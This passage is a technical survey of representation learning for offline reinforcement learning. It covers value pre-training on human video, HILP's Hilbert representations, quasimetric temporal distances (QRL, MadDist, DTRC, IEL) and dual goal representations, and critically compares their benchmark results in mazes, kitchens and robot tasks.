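No later robot paper appears to have repeated V-PTR's comparison of ICVF, VIP and no video under one offline algorithm. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 pre-train value functions on human video, but they use these functions differently from V-PTR, and the benefit of the pre-training remains uncertain.

The closest successor to V-PTR is *ViVa* (Dashora, Ghosh and Levine, 2025), which shares two authors with it. They trained an ICVF on Ego4D, fine-tuned it on recordings from a robot simulator, and added its value V(s,g) to the task's reward during online learning. With little simulator data, pre-training on the human video roughly doubled performance on a pick-and-place task, and the gain shrank as the simulator data grew. Without any simulator data, the value function performed poorly. This agrees with V-PTR's weak results without robot pre-training, although the *ViVa*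 experiments used no real robot.

Dashora and colleagues also dropped ICVF's factorised form, because an unrestricted network gave better values. Ghosh and colleagues had also found that this improved the values, but it made the features worse. The factorisation therefore seems worth keeping only when a later task will use the encoder.

Two real-robot systems went back to learning from the time gaps in recordings. *ROVE* (2026) first trains a humanoid's value function on robot and human demonstrations to predict the return to the end of each recording. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the return on a successful recording is minus the number of steps left. Further training on the robot's tasks uses temporal-difference learning with expectile regression. The value function takes only states as input because humans and robots don't share a set of actions. Over three rounds of practice with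 human corrections, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

Those gains come from the whole system. The evidence that human video helps is a plot of one held-out attempt, in which a value function trained without it rated a half-erased board too highly. The paper does not report how well a robot performs when its value function is trained without human video.

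*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect. They pre-trained three models on human video: a policy, a model that predicts the results of actions, and a value function. After a failed attempt, the robot generates alternative actions, predicts their results and learns from the one with the highest value. Across seven tasks on two robots, average success rose from 40% with imitation alone to 81%.

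On five of those tasks, leaving out human video lowered success from 85.3% to 52.0%, but the video was removed from all three models at once. Chen and colleagues also kept a policy pre-trained on robot data and switched only the prediction model and the value function from robot data to human video. Success rose from 61.3% to 69.3% (46 to 52 of 75 attempts), which could easily be chance. Even a clear gain would not show that value training on video produces better features, because the value function works on image features from a frozen general-purpose encoder.

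## HILP: temporal distance as straight-line distance

Hilbert foundation policies (HILP) pre-train behaviour as well as a representation, whereas VIP and ICVF pre-train values or features and need another algorithm to learn how to act. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024) maps states into a space where straight-line distance represents temporal distance, then trains one policy to move through that space in any direction. For a new goal or reward function, the agent only has to work out which direction to move, so it can act without further training.

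### Learning the map

A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, which defines both lengths and angles. In HILP's experiments, it is simply the space of vectors of 32 or 50 numbers, with ordinary Euclidean distance. Ideal features would satisfy

d(s,g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

for every pair of states, where d is the temporal distance. Park and colleagues call an encoder of this kind a Hilbert representation.

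HILP and VIP use the same formula for the value, V(s,g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖, but train it differently. Write D(s) for the distance from φ(s) to φ(g). For a recorded step from s to s′ that starts away from the goal, HILP minimises the expectile loss of

D(s) − 1 − γD(s′)

where D(s′) comes from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. This is the loss that ChronoForest uses, with −D as the value. In the maze experiments, steps that imply a shorter distance than the current estimate get a weight of 0.95, and steps that imply a longer one get 0.05. The estimate therefore follows the fast routes in the data, whereas VIP's loss gives most weight to the slow ones. HILP also draws 37.5% of its goals from anywhere in the dataset and the rest from later in the same recording, so its distances can join parts of different recordings.

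This stage uses no actions, so recordings without them would be enough. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) and *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026) both train Hilbert representations without actions, from pairs of consecutive states, as comparison models. The policy stage, however, needs actions. Park and colleagues trained both stages on the same datasets, all of which included actions, so their experiments don't show how well features learned from action-free video would work for a policy trained on a smaller set of recordings with actions.

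### From the map to behaviour

To train the policy, HILP draws a random direction z, a vector of length 1, and rewards each step for moving the features that way:

r = ⟨φ(s′) − φ(s), z⟩

If a step moves two-dimensional features by (0.6, 0.8), its reward is 0.6 for the direction (1, 0), 0.8 for (0, 1) and −0.6 for (−1, 0). Without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the total distance travelled along z, so the policy learns to go as far as it can in that direction. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy π(a|s,z) on the recorded actions, and every recorded step can be used to train every direction.

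To reach a goal g, the agent sets z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) and updates it as it moves. For a general reward function, it finds the z that minimises

E[ (r − ⟨f, z⟩)² ], where f = φ(s′) − φ(s)

Linear regression of the reward r onto the features f gives z = E[f fᵀ]⁻¹ E[r f]. In the experiments, the regression used 10,000 recorded states labelled with the new reward. If the fit is exact, the policy for direction z has already been trained on this reward, up to a constant factor. If the fit is poor, the agent optimizes only the part of the reward that is linear in f.

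For their tests on new rewards, Park and colleagues replaced f with φ(s) minus the average of φ over the dataset, which worked better. The original f can't represent a reward for staying in one place, because φ doesn't change when the agent stays still, so the predicted reward is zero for every z. The centred version can represent such a reward because it depends on the agent's current state.

Neither version can represent every reward. In a corridor of eleven cells, for example, exact distances force the features onto a straight line. If only the middle cell gives a reward and the data covers the corridor evenly, the regression gives z = 0, because the rewarded cell is at the average position. The task is easy if the middle cell is given as a goal instead, since the agent then updates its direction at each step. Even with perfect distances, a single fixed direction therefore works less well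 than a goal for some tasks.

### When the straight line is the best route

Park and colleagues prove that moving straight towards φ(g) is optimal if two errors are small. The embedding error ε_e is the largest difference between the true temporal distance and the distance in feature space. The movement error ε_d measures how far the best available step ends from the ideal point, one unit closer to the goal on the straight line. The condition is

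4ε_e + ε_d < 1

An optimal step shortens the temporal distance by exactly 1. The proof shows that the step chosen in feature space shortens it by an amount within 4ε_e + ε_d of 1. Two of the four ε_e terms come from converting between true and embedded distances before and after the step. The other two cover goals that the encoder places less than one unit away. Temporal distances are whole numbers, so if 4ε_e + ε_d is below 1, the discrepancy must be 0 and the step is optimal.

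Even if the movement error is zero, the condition requires every distance to be accurate to within a quarter of a step. Training with a discount rules this out for all but the nearest goals. A goal eight steps away has a discounted distance of (1 − 0.99⁸)/0.01 = 7.73 at γ = 0.99, so features that match the discounted distances perfectly are off by 0.27. The policy in the proof also picks the single step that moves furthest towards the goal, while the trained policy maximises a discounted sum of rewards along a fixed direction. The theorem shows why the idea makes sense, but it doesn't cover long routes through a maze.

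Discounting also makes the shortest path to a goal curve in feature space. If the features match the discounted distances exactly, the correct first step points about 37° away from the straight line to a goal 25 steps away, and about 82° away for a goal 200 steps away. An agent that aims directly at a distant goal may therefore barely distinguish a good step from a useless one.

Midpoint planning reduces this problem by giving the agent a nearer target. Before acting, it encodes 50,000 states from the dataset. At each step it then looks for the state w that minimises the larger of two distances:

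max( ‖φ(s) − φ(w)‖, ‖φ(w) − φ(g)‖ )

The best w is about halfway to the goal. The agent can repeat the search between s and w to find a quarter point, and once more to find an eighth point, which would turn a goal 200 steps away into a target 25 steps away. The search needs only simple arithmetic because the features of all candidates are already available.

### Mazes and kitchens

Park and colleagues tested goal-reaching with a simulated ant in mazes and a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The "ultra" maze is twice the size of the "large" one. The kitchen score is the percentage of four subtasks completed. The table compares HILP with implicit Q-learning and imitation, both trained specifically to reach goals, and reports means and standard deviations over eight seeds.

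| Dataset | HILP | HILP with planning | Goal-conditioned Q-learning | Goal-conditioned imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, diverse | 46.0 ± 12.7 | 64.5 ± 10.2 | 56.0 ± 6.0 | 15.0 ± 9.3 |
| Large maze, play | 49.0 ± 8.8 | 58.8 ± 11.2 | 56.0 ± 25.7 | 12.0 ± 5.9 |
| Ultra maze, diverse | 21.2 ± 11.2 | 59.2 ± 12.7 | 40.8 ± 11.1 | 30.5 ± 10.1 |
| Ultra maze, play | 22.2 ± 11.4 | 50.8 ± 9.6 | 41.8 ± 9.0 | 26.5 ± 6.2 |
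| Kitchen, partial | 63.9 ± 5.7 | 59.7 ± 5.1 | 56.4 ± 8.4 | 52.7 ± 11.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 55.5 ± 9.5 | 51.9 ± 8.3 | 59.5 ± 3.8 | 58.8 ± 8.0 |
| Kitchen from images, partial | 59.9 ± 4.0 | 52.1 ± 5.3 | 63.6 ± 4.2 | 63.2 ± 3.7 |
| Kitchen from images, mixed | 55.9 ± 9.7 | 54.1 ± 13.4 | 52.9 ± 4.7 | 57.5 ± 4.2 |

Without planning, HILP did worse than goal-conditioned Q-learning in all four maze settings, and worse than plain imitation in the ultra maze. Planning more than doubled its score there, which fits the idea that its directions are good enough for nearer goals but unreliable for distant ones. However, comparing HILP with planning to Q-learning favors HILP, because the Q-learning agent had no planner.

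HILP and the dedicated methods scored roughly the same on the kitchen datasets, and planning lowered the average score on every one. Matching the dedicated methods is still a good result for a policy that can also be directed by a reward function. Forward-backward representations and three other general-purpose methods scored zero in every maze.

Park and colleagues also trained a second policy on the task's reward to choose which direction to give the HILP policy. They compared this with OPAL, which learns skills by compressing short stretches of recorded behaviour. Over six datasets, HILP averaged 51.3 and OPAL averaged 45.7. HILP scored about twice as high as OPAL in the ultra maze, but ten points lower on one kitchen dataset. The directions therefore seem useful as building blocks for a policy trained on a reward when the routes are long.

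### New rewards without training

The main test of reward-specified tasks used ExORL, a set of recordings of agents exploring without a task. Park and colleagues used four simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and an arm called Jaco. Each robot had four tasks, such as running or flipping, and four datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm. With four seeds, this made 256 runs for each of the nine methods compared. These were HILP, forward-backward representations, six other ways of learning features, and a goal-conditioned agent whose goal was the state with the highest reward in the dataset.

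HILP had the best overall score, measured as the average of the middle half of the runs. It scored higher than the goal-conditioned agent on the walker (692 to 541) and the cheetah (573 to 320), but slightly lower on the quadruped (522 to 533). These figures are published returns out of 1,000, averaged over tasks and datasets.

Park and colleagues take the gap as evidence that HILP learns more varied behaviour than goal-reaching. This is probably part of the explanation, but the goal-conditioned agent also received a worse description of the task. Running means keeping up a speed, which no single state captures. An agent that heads for the fastest frame in the data may have no reason to continue once it reaches it. The gap therefore shows that a goal is a poor substitute for many rewards, but not that temporal distances make better features, because the methods also differ in how they train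 the policy and describe the task.

Comparing HILP with the other feature learners tests the features more closely, and HILP's lead over them was uneven. On the quadruped, random features averaged 542, slightly more than HILP. On the cheetah, features trained to predict the action between two states averaged 631.

In the appendix, Park and colleagues report setting τ to 0.5 for the reward tests, so the distances average over what the exploring agents did next. The features that performed best on new rewards were therefore closer to distances under the data-collecting policy than to true temporal distances, which makes the results harder to connect with shortest routes. Half of the directions in policy training also came from goals instead of being chosen at random.

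The arm was an exception. Its tasks were to reach one of four corners, and HILP did better with a goal than with regression. On one dataset, switching to a goal raised the average return from 9 to 61 out of 250. The goal version also used τ = 0.9 and the original step-by-step reward, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the goal.

When the agents saw camera images instead of exact states, HILP's average returns fell to 307 for the walker, 483 for the cheetah and 220 for the quadruped. Its overall score was still higher than those of the two competing methods in this test, but most of that lead came from the cheetah. On the walker, features trained to predict the next observation did better than HILP, with an average of 400.

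HILP's scores on these tasks also vary a lot between implementations. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented HILP and six other methods from scratch in one codebase and tested them on one of the same four datasets. The table gives average returns for that dataset.

| Robot | Park and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 655 | 393 |
| Cheetah | 529 | 116 |
| Quadruped | 575 | 352 |

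Park and colleagues tuned HILP for each robot on this dataset, while Zheng and colleagues shared settings between methods where they could, so HILP may need careful tuning for rewards of this kind. Zheng and colleagues found HILP much stronger on goal-reaching tasks, where it was the best method in three of four groups of tasks with exact states.

### What a symmetric map cannot show

Park and colleagues name three limits of their features. The first is that the distance they encode is symmetric, as VIP's is. Suppose an agent can drop off a ledge in 1 step but needs 21 steps to walk back up. The features must assign the same distance to both trips. If both are equally common in training and the targets are fixed, expectile regression with τ = 0.95 settles on 2 steps, which makes the climb look almost as easy as the drop. Park and colleagues expect this to cause problems in strongly asymmetric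 environments, such as those where gravity matters.

Even if every trip takes equally long both ways, an exact map may not exist. For example, if four rooms A, B, C and D form a ring, neighbours are one step apart and opposite rooms are two steps apart. Since A and C are 2 apart and B is 1 from each, B must lie halfway between them. The same is true of D, so B and D would have to be at the same point, although they are two steps apart. More dimensions don't help. A square with sides of 1 is one compromise, but its diagonals are 1.41 instead of 2.

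The third limit is that discounting compresses long distances. Park and colleagues therefore describe their objective as finding the best discounted approximation of the environment, not an exact copy.

The HILP paper responds to all three limits by pointing out that HILP keeps only the features and discards the value function that produced them. The policy then learns new values from recorded actions and their real outcomes. At the ledge, it can learn that jumping up achieves nothing, even if the map implies otherwise. This is a fair answer for policy training, but choosing a direction towards a goal still relies on the map, and that direction may point up the ledge when the only route is the path around it. Midpoint planning depends on the distances even more directly, because it compares them to choose a target.

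In one of the mazes, Park and colleagues found that agents using features with smaller distance errors generally reached goals more often, so these errors seem to matter in practice. They had no exact distances for this test, so they measured the errors against a separately trained value function.

Later work tries to remove the symmetry. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (Boock, Akgül and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for moving in the wrong direction. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) uses HILP's symmetric distance, without the directional policy, as a baseline.

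### Planning over short distances

The most successful later use of these features keeps the symmetric distance but relies on it only over short ranges. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) groups a dataset's states into clusters spaced at regular distances in HILP's feature space. The spacing is 8 units in the ant mazes. Clusters within that distance of each other are connected in a graph, even if no recorded trajectory links them. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route to the goal, and a policy conditioned on direction moves the ant from one cluster to the next.

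Baek and colleagues also discard recorded states after which the agent wandered. For each state, they compare the direction in feature space to the state 8 steps later with the direction to the first later state 8 units away. If the two directions differ much, they leave the state out of the graph. In the datasets where they tested this filter, only 2–8% of states remained.

In their hardest test, the agent has to join pieces of different recordings to cross a giant maze. Their method scored 88.3, HIQL scored 1.0, and a hierarchical version of HILP that learns to choose its own intermediate targets scored 0.0. Without the filter, their method scored 75.3. With camera images as input, the full method scored 55.8 and hierarchical HILP 3.6. Both methods use the same kind of features, so the features must already have contained enough local information to cross the maze, and choosing the intermediate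 targets was the harder part.

In a control experiment, Baek and colleagues trained the final policy on random directions, as HILP does, and the score in the giant maze dropped from 88.3 to 5.3. Training on directions towards states that the recording reached a fixed number of steps later gave 86.0. Most random directions in a space with many dimensions probably lead nowhere that the ant can go, so training on them wastes much of the policy's capacity. Random directions lowered the score less in another maze, from 94.2 to 83.6, where the recordings came from more random exploration.

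## Quasimetric distances: keeping the direction of time

Baek and colleagues got good results from a symmetric distance by relying on it only over short ranges. A quasimetric instead lets the distance depend on direction, so the distance up a ledge can be greater than the distance down. Researchers have tested such distances almost entirely on tasks where an agent must reach a goal state, so the results give little evidence about tasks specified by a reward.

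### Why the cost of reaching a state is a quasimetric

Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and let d(a,b) be the smallest total penalty for getting from a to b. Going from a to c by way of b is one possible route, so d(a,c) can't be more than d(a,b) + d(b,c). Staying put incurs no penalty, so d(a,a) = 0. Nothing requires d(a,b) to equal d(b,a). These properties make d a quasimetric, so restricting a network's outputs to quasimetrics excludes no correct answer. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, also prove the converse, that every quasimetric gives the smallest total penalties in some environment.

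The number of steps an imperfect agent takes between places doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent can walk from the hall to the kitchen in 1 step and from the kitchen to the garden in 1 more, but when its goal is the garden, it leaves the hall by the front door and takes 10 steps. Many standard algorithms estimate the values of imperfect policies like this one while searching for the optimal policy, and a quasimetric network can't represent those values.

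### Building the inequality into a network

One construction adds a directed term to a symmetric one. An encoder turns each state into a vector, and two small networks turn that vector into two sets of coordinates, S(s) and A(s). The distance is

d(s,g) = α · ( ‖S(s) − S(g)‖ + max_j max( A_j(g) − A_j(s), 0 ) )

where A_j is the j-th coordinate of A and α is a learned positive scale. The first term is the straight-line distance that HILP uses. The second is the largest rise in any coordinate of A on the way from s to g, and it ignores falls.

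An agent can drop off the ledge in 1 step but needs 21 steps to climb it. The distance can match both numbers if α = 1, the top and bottom are a symmetric distance of 1 apart, and A has one coordinate, equal to 20 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Going down, the coordinate falls, so the distance is 1 + 0 = 1. Going up, it rises by 20, so the distance is 1 + 20 = 21.

The triangle inequality holds for any network weights. Straight-line distance satisfies it. For the directed term, the change in a coordinate from a to c is the change from a to b plus the change from b to c. Replacing a fall with zero cannot make that sum smaller, so the rise from a to c is at most the sum of the two rises. This is true of every coordinate and therefore of the largest rise.

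The directed term also removes HILP's other geometric limit, that straight-line distances can't fit four rooms in a ring. In any finite environment where every state can reach every other, A can represent distances exactly with one coordinate per state, where A_j(s) is the minimum number of steps from state j to s. By the triangle inequality, no coordinate rises by more than d(s,g) from s to g, and the coordinate for s rises by exactly d(s,g), so the largest rise equals the distance. Practical networks have far fewer coordinates than states, so they only approximate these distances.

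Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) introduced the combination of a symmetric and a directed term in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Agents that used it for their Q-function needed less experience to learn to reach goals than agents with other network designs. Wang and colleagues instead use the interval quasimetric embedding (IQE), which measures the intervals by which one state's coordinates exceed another's and counts overlapping parts once.

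### Pulling states apart

The network guarantees a quasimetric but not the right one. Wang and colleagues find the right one with quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which solves a constrained problem:

maximise the average of d(s,g) over random pairs of states, subject to d(s,s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains. The shortest chain goes taut first, and its length is then the distance between the objects.

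The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a recorded route from s to g has n steps, each with a distance of at most 1, then d(s,g) ≤ n. The shortest route gives the tightest upper bound. The true temporal distance equals this bound for every pair and satisfies all the constraints, so it is the solution. The steps of a route can come from different recordings, so QRL can stitch recordings together without temporal-difference learning. When every step counts as 1, this stage needs no actions or rewards.

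The argument assumes a deterministic environment. If a jump across a gap succeeds once in 100 attempts, that one success caps the distance across the gap at 1, just as if the agent could make the jump at will. QRL therefore has the same optimistic bias toward lucky outcomes as action-free expectile regression.

The implementation is also looser than the theorem, because it limits the average squared excess over 1 instead of every step's excess. A step that is rare in the data, such as one through a seldom-used doorway, can therefore exceed 1 with little effect on the average. If no recorded route connects two states, nothing limits the distance between them. Wang and colleagues also reduce the influence of distances that are already large, because maximising the plain average tends to inflate the network's weights and slow training.

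The QRL paper tests the method on MountainCar, in which an agent drives a car to the top of a hill. Gravity and momentum make many trips much harder in one direction than in the other. The training data came from random driving, and the agents then had to reach the hilltop or one of nine other combinations of position and speed. A score of 100 means an agent performed as well as one that knows the exact dynamics.

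| Method | Top of hill | Nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Q-learning | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Exact shortest paths through recorded steps | 69.2 | 75.9 |

Removing the direction made no difference for the hilltop goal but lowered performance on the other goals by 12 points. This fits the geometry, because a symmetric distance can assign any values to trips towards one fixed goal, and conflicts arise only when the same states serve as both starts and goals.

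Q-learning with a quasimetric network did as well as QRL, so on this task the network mattered more than the objective. But on a simulated robot arm that learned from its own practice, Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the weakest methods, while QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the experience that contrastive reinforcement learning needed. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to continuous actions, which force Q-learning to estimate the values of imperfect policies.

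Trained on fixed recordings of a ball moving through mazes, QRL averaged 162.9 on random goals and contrastive reinforcement learning averaged 150.7, on a scale where a hand-written controller scores 100. The recordings included actions, which QRL used to train its policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder could be a general representation, but they used it only for reaching goals.

A good distance does not guarantee a good policy. *TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) used QRL's objective to train features compared by straight-line distance, which is the same in both directions, and rewarded a separate policy for reducing the distance to the goal. In the ant experiments, this worked better than QRL's full method, which chooses actions through a learned model of the dynamics and struggled to reach goals. It also worked better when both methods learned from a fixed dataset. In these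 experiments, how the policy used the distance mattered more than whether the distance had a direction. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their features would be a handicap in strongly asymmetric environments.

### Learning the minimum action distance

QRL only bounds the distance between consecutive states, although a recording also bounds the distance between states further apart. If s_j comes j − i steps after s_i, the shortest route from s_i to s_j has at most j − i steps. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (June 2025) uses these longer gaps as well. It defines the minimum action distance from one state to another as the smallest number of steps in which the second can be reached with nonzero probability. In a deterministic environment this is the temporal distance, and otherwise it is a lower bound on the number of steps taken.

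The main algorithm, MadDist, needs only sequences of states. Its loss has three terms:

1. For two states from one recording, ( d(s_i,s_j)/(j−i) − 1 )² pulls the distance towards the recorded gap.
2. For random pairs of states, max( 1 − d(s,s′)/500, 0 )² pushes the distance up towards 500.
3. For pairs at most 6 steps apart, max( d(s_i,s_j) − (j−i), 0 )² penalises distances above the recorded gap.

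The first term divides by the gap, which gives short gaps more weight and makes the learned distance depend less on the habits of the data-collecting policy. Suppose half the recordings take 1 step between two states and the other half take 11. Ordinary squared error is minimized at the average of 6 steps, while the first term is minimized at 1.08, close to the true distance of 1. The researchers chose this scaling to stop long gaps from dominating, but it also works much like expectile regression. If every recording between the two states included a detour, only the triangle inequality and shortcuts through other recordings could correct the estimate.

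Most work on temporal distance never compares its estimates with the true distances, so the researchers built environments where they could compute them. In one grid, an agent must fetch a key before it can pass a door, and it can never put the key down. In another, falling off a cliff returns the agent to the start, which is sometimes the quickest way back. A third grid replaces half of the agent's actions with random ones, which slows the agent down but creates no lucky shortcuts, so it is a mild test of randomness. For point and ant mazes, the researchers approximated the true distances with the shortest path through the maze's floor plan, which ignores the ant's body.

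MadDist was the most accurate method across these environments. Its distances correlated better with the true distances than those from QRL or HILP's features, and their ratio to the true distances varied less. HILP's features did especially badly at the cliff, where direction matters most. A version of MadDist that uses temporal-difference targets was less accurate than both MadDist and QRL.

The researchers then used each distance to reach goals in mazes. A simple planner tried random action sequences in the true simulator and kept the one that ended closest to the goal. PlanDist is an earlier method that also fits recorded gaps, but with a symmetric distance. The table gives success rates in percent. The "stitch" recordings contain only short trips that the agent has to combine.

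| Maze and recordings | MadDist | QRL | PlanDist | PlanDist with direction | HILP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium, random behaviour | 80 | 49 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Point, medium, navigate | 100 | 86 | 77 | 89 | 55 |
| Point, medium, stitch | 100 | 81 | 61 | 51 | 67 |
| Point, large, navigate | 100 | 97 | 76 | 99 | 22 |
| Point, large, stitch | 100 | 90 | 45 | 17 | 17 |
| Point, giant, navigate | 93 | 87 | 69 | 77 | 16 |
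| Point, giant, stitch | 99 | 95 | 58 | 22 | 5 |

Symmetry can't be the main reason HILP's features scored low, because PlanDist is also symmetric and did much better in the large and giant mazes. Making PlanDist directional raised its scores on all three "navigate" datasets and lowered them on all three "stitch" datasets. The training loss therefore seems to matter more than direction in these mazes, where the ball can roll either way along a corridor. HILP's discounting probably lowers its scores, because it compresses the long distances this planner depends on.

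This test shows more directly than most whether a distance is accurate, because the result does not depend on a learned policy. It does not measure whether the encoder's features help with tasks other than reaching a goal.

### Short gaps as anchors for images

The mazes above use exact states, whereas *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (October 2026) applies a directed distance to camera images, using a method called DTRC. DTRC starts with the frozen features of LeWorldModel (LeWM), a network that predicts how an image's features will change after an action. From these features, it learns a vector of 128 numbers and the symmetric-plus-directed distance described earlier, with 64 coordinates in each term.

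Recorded gaps of up to 8 steps serve as anchors that fix the scale. For a goal further away, or in another recording, the target is

8 + d(s_{t+8}, g)

which combines 8 observed steps with the network's own estimate of the rest. Expectile regression favours the shorter targets. DTRC also trains its features to predict the result of each recorded action, so it needs more than action-free video. The policy then copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those after which the distance to the goal fell most.

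On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.845 with gaps of 1 to 100 steps in held-out recordings. The correlation was 0.80 for moving between two rooms, 0.51 for an arm reaching a target, and 0.22 for moving a cube. A low correlation does not necessarily mean the learned distance is wrong, because the recorded gap may include detours. Gaps of 1 to 8 steps are easier to judge, since DTRC trains on them directly. On these, the learned distance differed from the recorded gap by an average of about 1.5 steps on three of the tasks and 0.74 on the cube. Always predicting 4.5 steps would give an average difference of 2, so the anchors fix the scale only roughly.

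DTRC succeeded in 90.7% of attempts on PushT, 100% on the two-room and reaching tasks, and 96% on the cube. It matched LeWM's own planner on PushT and beat it by 14.7, 24 and 30 percentage points on the other three. Part of that gain doesn't come from temporal distance, because the same policy network, trained by plain imitation without DTRC's features or weights, already beat the planner in the two rooms (94.7%) and on the cube (91.3%). Adding the features and weights raised success from 68% to 100% on the reaching task and by 5 to 9 points on the others. Because both were added at once, the comparison can't show whether the features are a better input or the distance only selects better actions to copy.

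Removing the directed term had almost no effect on success. Without it, success was 90% on PushT and 98.7% on the cube, compared with 90.7% and 96% for the full method, and the other two tasks stayed at 100%. This is surprising for PushT, where the full model gave the return trip a longer distance for 93% of the pairs. The goals in this test were only 25 recorded steps away, and the policy learned from recordings that already moved in a feasible direction, so it may rarely have had to rule out impossible trips.

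Six more image-based tasks gave a less favourable picture. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Point maze | Two cubes | Scene | Ant maze | Humanoid maze | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM planner | 13.3 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 32.0 | 82.0 | 24.7 |
| Goal-conditioned imitation | 28.7 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 28.0 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 16.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 30.0 | 84.0 | 31.3 |
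| HILP | 22.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 28.7 | 81.3 | 40.0 |
| Inverse dynamics | 28.0 | 38.7 | 48.7 | 30.0 | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| DTRC | 11.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 31.3 | 84.7 | 40.0 |

Inverse dynamics here means a policy that predicts the recorded action from the current image, the goal and the time left. The HILP row keeps HILP's symmetric distance but replaces its directional policy with one trained on goals, so the comparison is more between the distances than between the full methods. Over the six tasks, DTRC averaged 45.9% and HILP 44.3%, a negligible difference.

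In the point maze, DTRC succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 28.7% for plain imitation. Yet its distance scored better on the usual diagnostics there than on any of the other five tasks. The rank correlation with recorded gaps was 0.74, and the distance to the goal fell on 85% of recorded steps. A distance can therefore order the frames of a recording well and still work poorly for choosing actions.

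DTRC's advantage appeared with more distant goals. For goals 100 recorded steps away, it averaged 18.9%, while the LeWM planner reached 10.7% and HILP 9.0%. Each method was trained once and evaluated five times, so the results don't show how much retraining would change them. All ten tasks involved reaching a goal image.

### Hitting times and a policy trained without goals

QRL and DTRC train their policies on goals taken from the recordings. HILP can train its policy on arbitrary directions in feature space, but its distance is symmetric. In May 2026, Boock and colleagues presented isomorphic embedding learning (IEL) as the first method to combine a directed distance that satisfies the triangle inequality with unsupervised policy training. They call policy training unsupervised only if the policy never receives a recorded state as its goal. Forward-backward representations do not meet this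 definition, even though they learn without rewards, because their usual training derives some of the policy's inputs from recorded states.

IEL's theory concerns the hitting time, which is the expected number of steps until a policy first reaches a goal. If the average next features are a linear function of the current ones, and a further technical condition holds, the hitting time is

H(s,g) = ⟨φ(g) − φ(s), ω_g⟩

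where ω_g is a vector specific to the goal and the policy. Swapping the start and the goal changes both the displacement and the vector, so the two directions can have different costs. Unlike the minimum action distance, an expected time also takes account of how often a lucky outcome occurs. Small errors in the linear model grow over long trips, by a factor of about 100 if the quantity that measures how slowly trips end is 0.99.

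The algorithm departs from this formula. It learns ω_g with a contrastive loss that only gives each goal a distinct vector, and it plans with

d = ‖φ(t) − φ(s)‖ · exp( β(1 − cos ξ) )

where ξ is the angle between the movement from s to t and the vector of the final goal. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, the factor ranges from 1 to e^0.2 = 1.22. For a given final goal, the costs of a trip and its reverse can therefore differ by at most 22%, far less than the ledge requires. IEL finds routes through a graph of 8,192 recorded states. Shortest routes in a graph always obey the triangle inequality, so this search would provide that property even for a distance that lacked it.

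In the "ultra" ant maze, IEL scored 79.0 and 73.8 on the two datasets with directed planning, and 62.5 and 65.2 with symmetric distances. HILP with midpoint planning scored 39.8 and 56.0. Park and colleagues had reported 59.2 and 50.8 for it, so IEL's lead over HILP on the first dataset is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Directed planning raised IEL's score on four of the six datasets and slightly lowered it on the other two. It is unclear why direction helps in a maze that an ant can cross either way. The extra factor favours movement aligned with the goal's vector, which may improve routes even if no trip is irreversible. Boock and colleagues left out QRL because it trains its policy on goals, so the experiments don't compare IEL with a true quasimetric network.

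The six datasets all test goal-reaching, but Boock and colleagues also analyse which rewards the features could support. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the features if the policy's average dynamics and reward are. The optimal value may not be linear, even when the dynamics and reward are, because the agent chooses the best of several actions. If one action is worth x and another 1 − x, the best value is the larger of the two, which is V-shaped in x. Boock and colleagues therefore write that the learned geometry is not "a universal reward solver".

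## Dual goal representations and the test with exact distances

One way to describe a goal is to list the number of steps to it from every other state. These numbers are also the coordinates that let a quasimetric network fit every temporal distance. In *Dual Goal Representations* (October 2025), Park and colleagues give the policy this description of the goal. In September 2026, another group computed the distances exactly in mazes and found that their accuracy hardly affected how often an agent reached its goal.

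### A goal as a list of distances

In a corridor of four cells, A to D, the dual representation of goal C is (2, 1, 0, 1), because C is 2 steps from A, 1 from B, 0 from itself and 1 from D. In general it is

φ∨(g) = ( d(s₁,g), d(s₂,g), …, d(s_n,g) )

With continuous states, the list becomes a function that takes any state and returns its distance to g. This function contains nothing about what the goal looks like.

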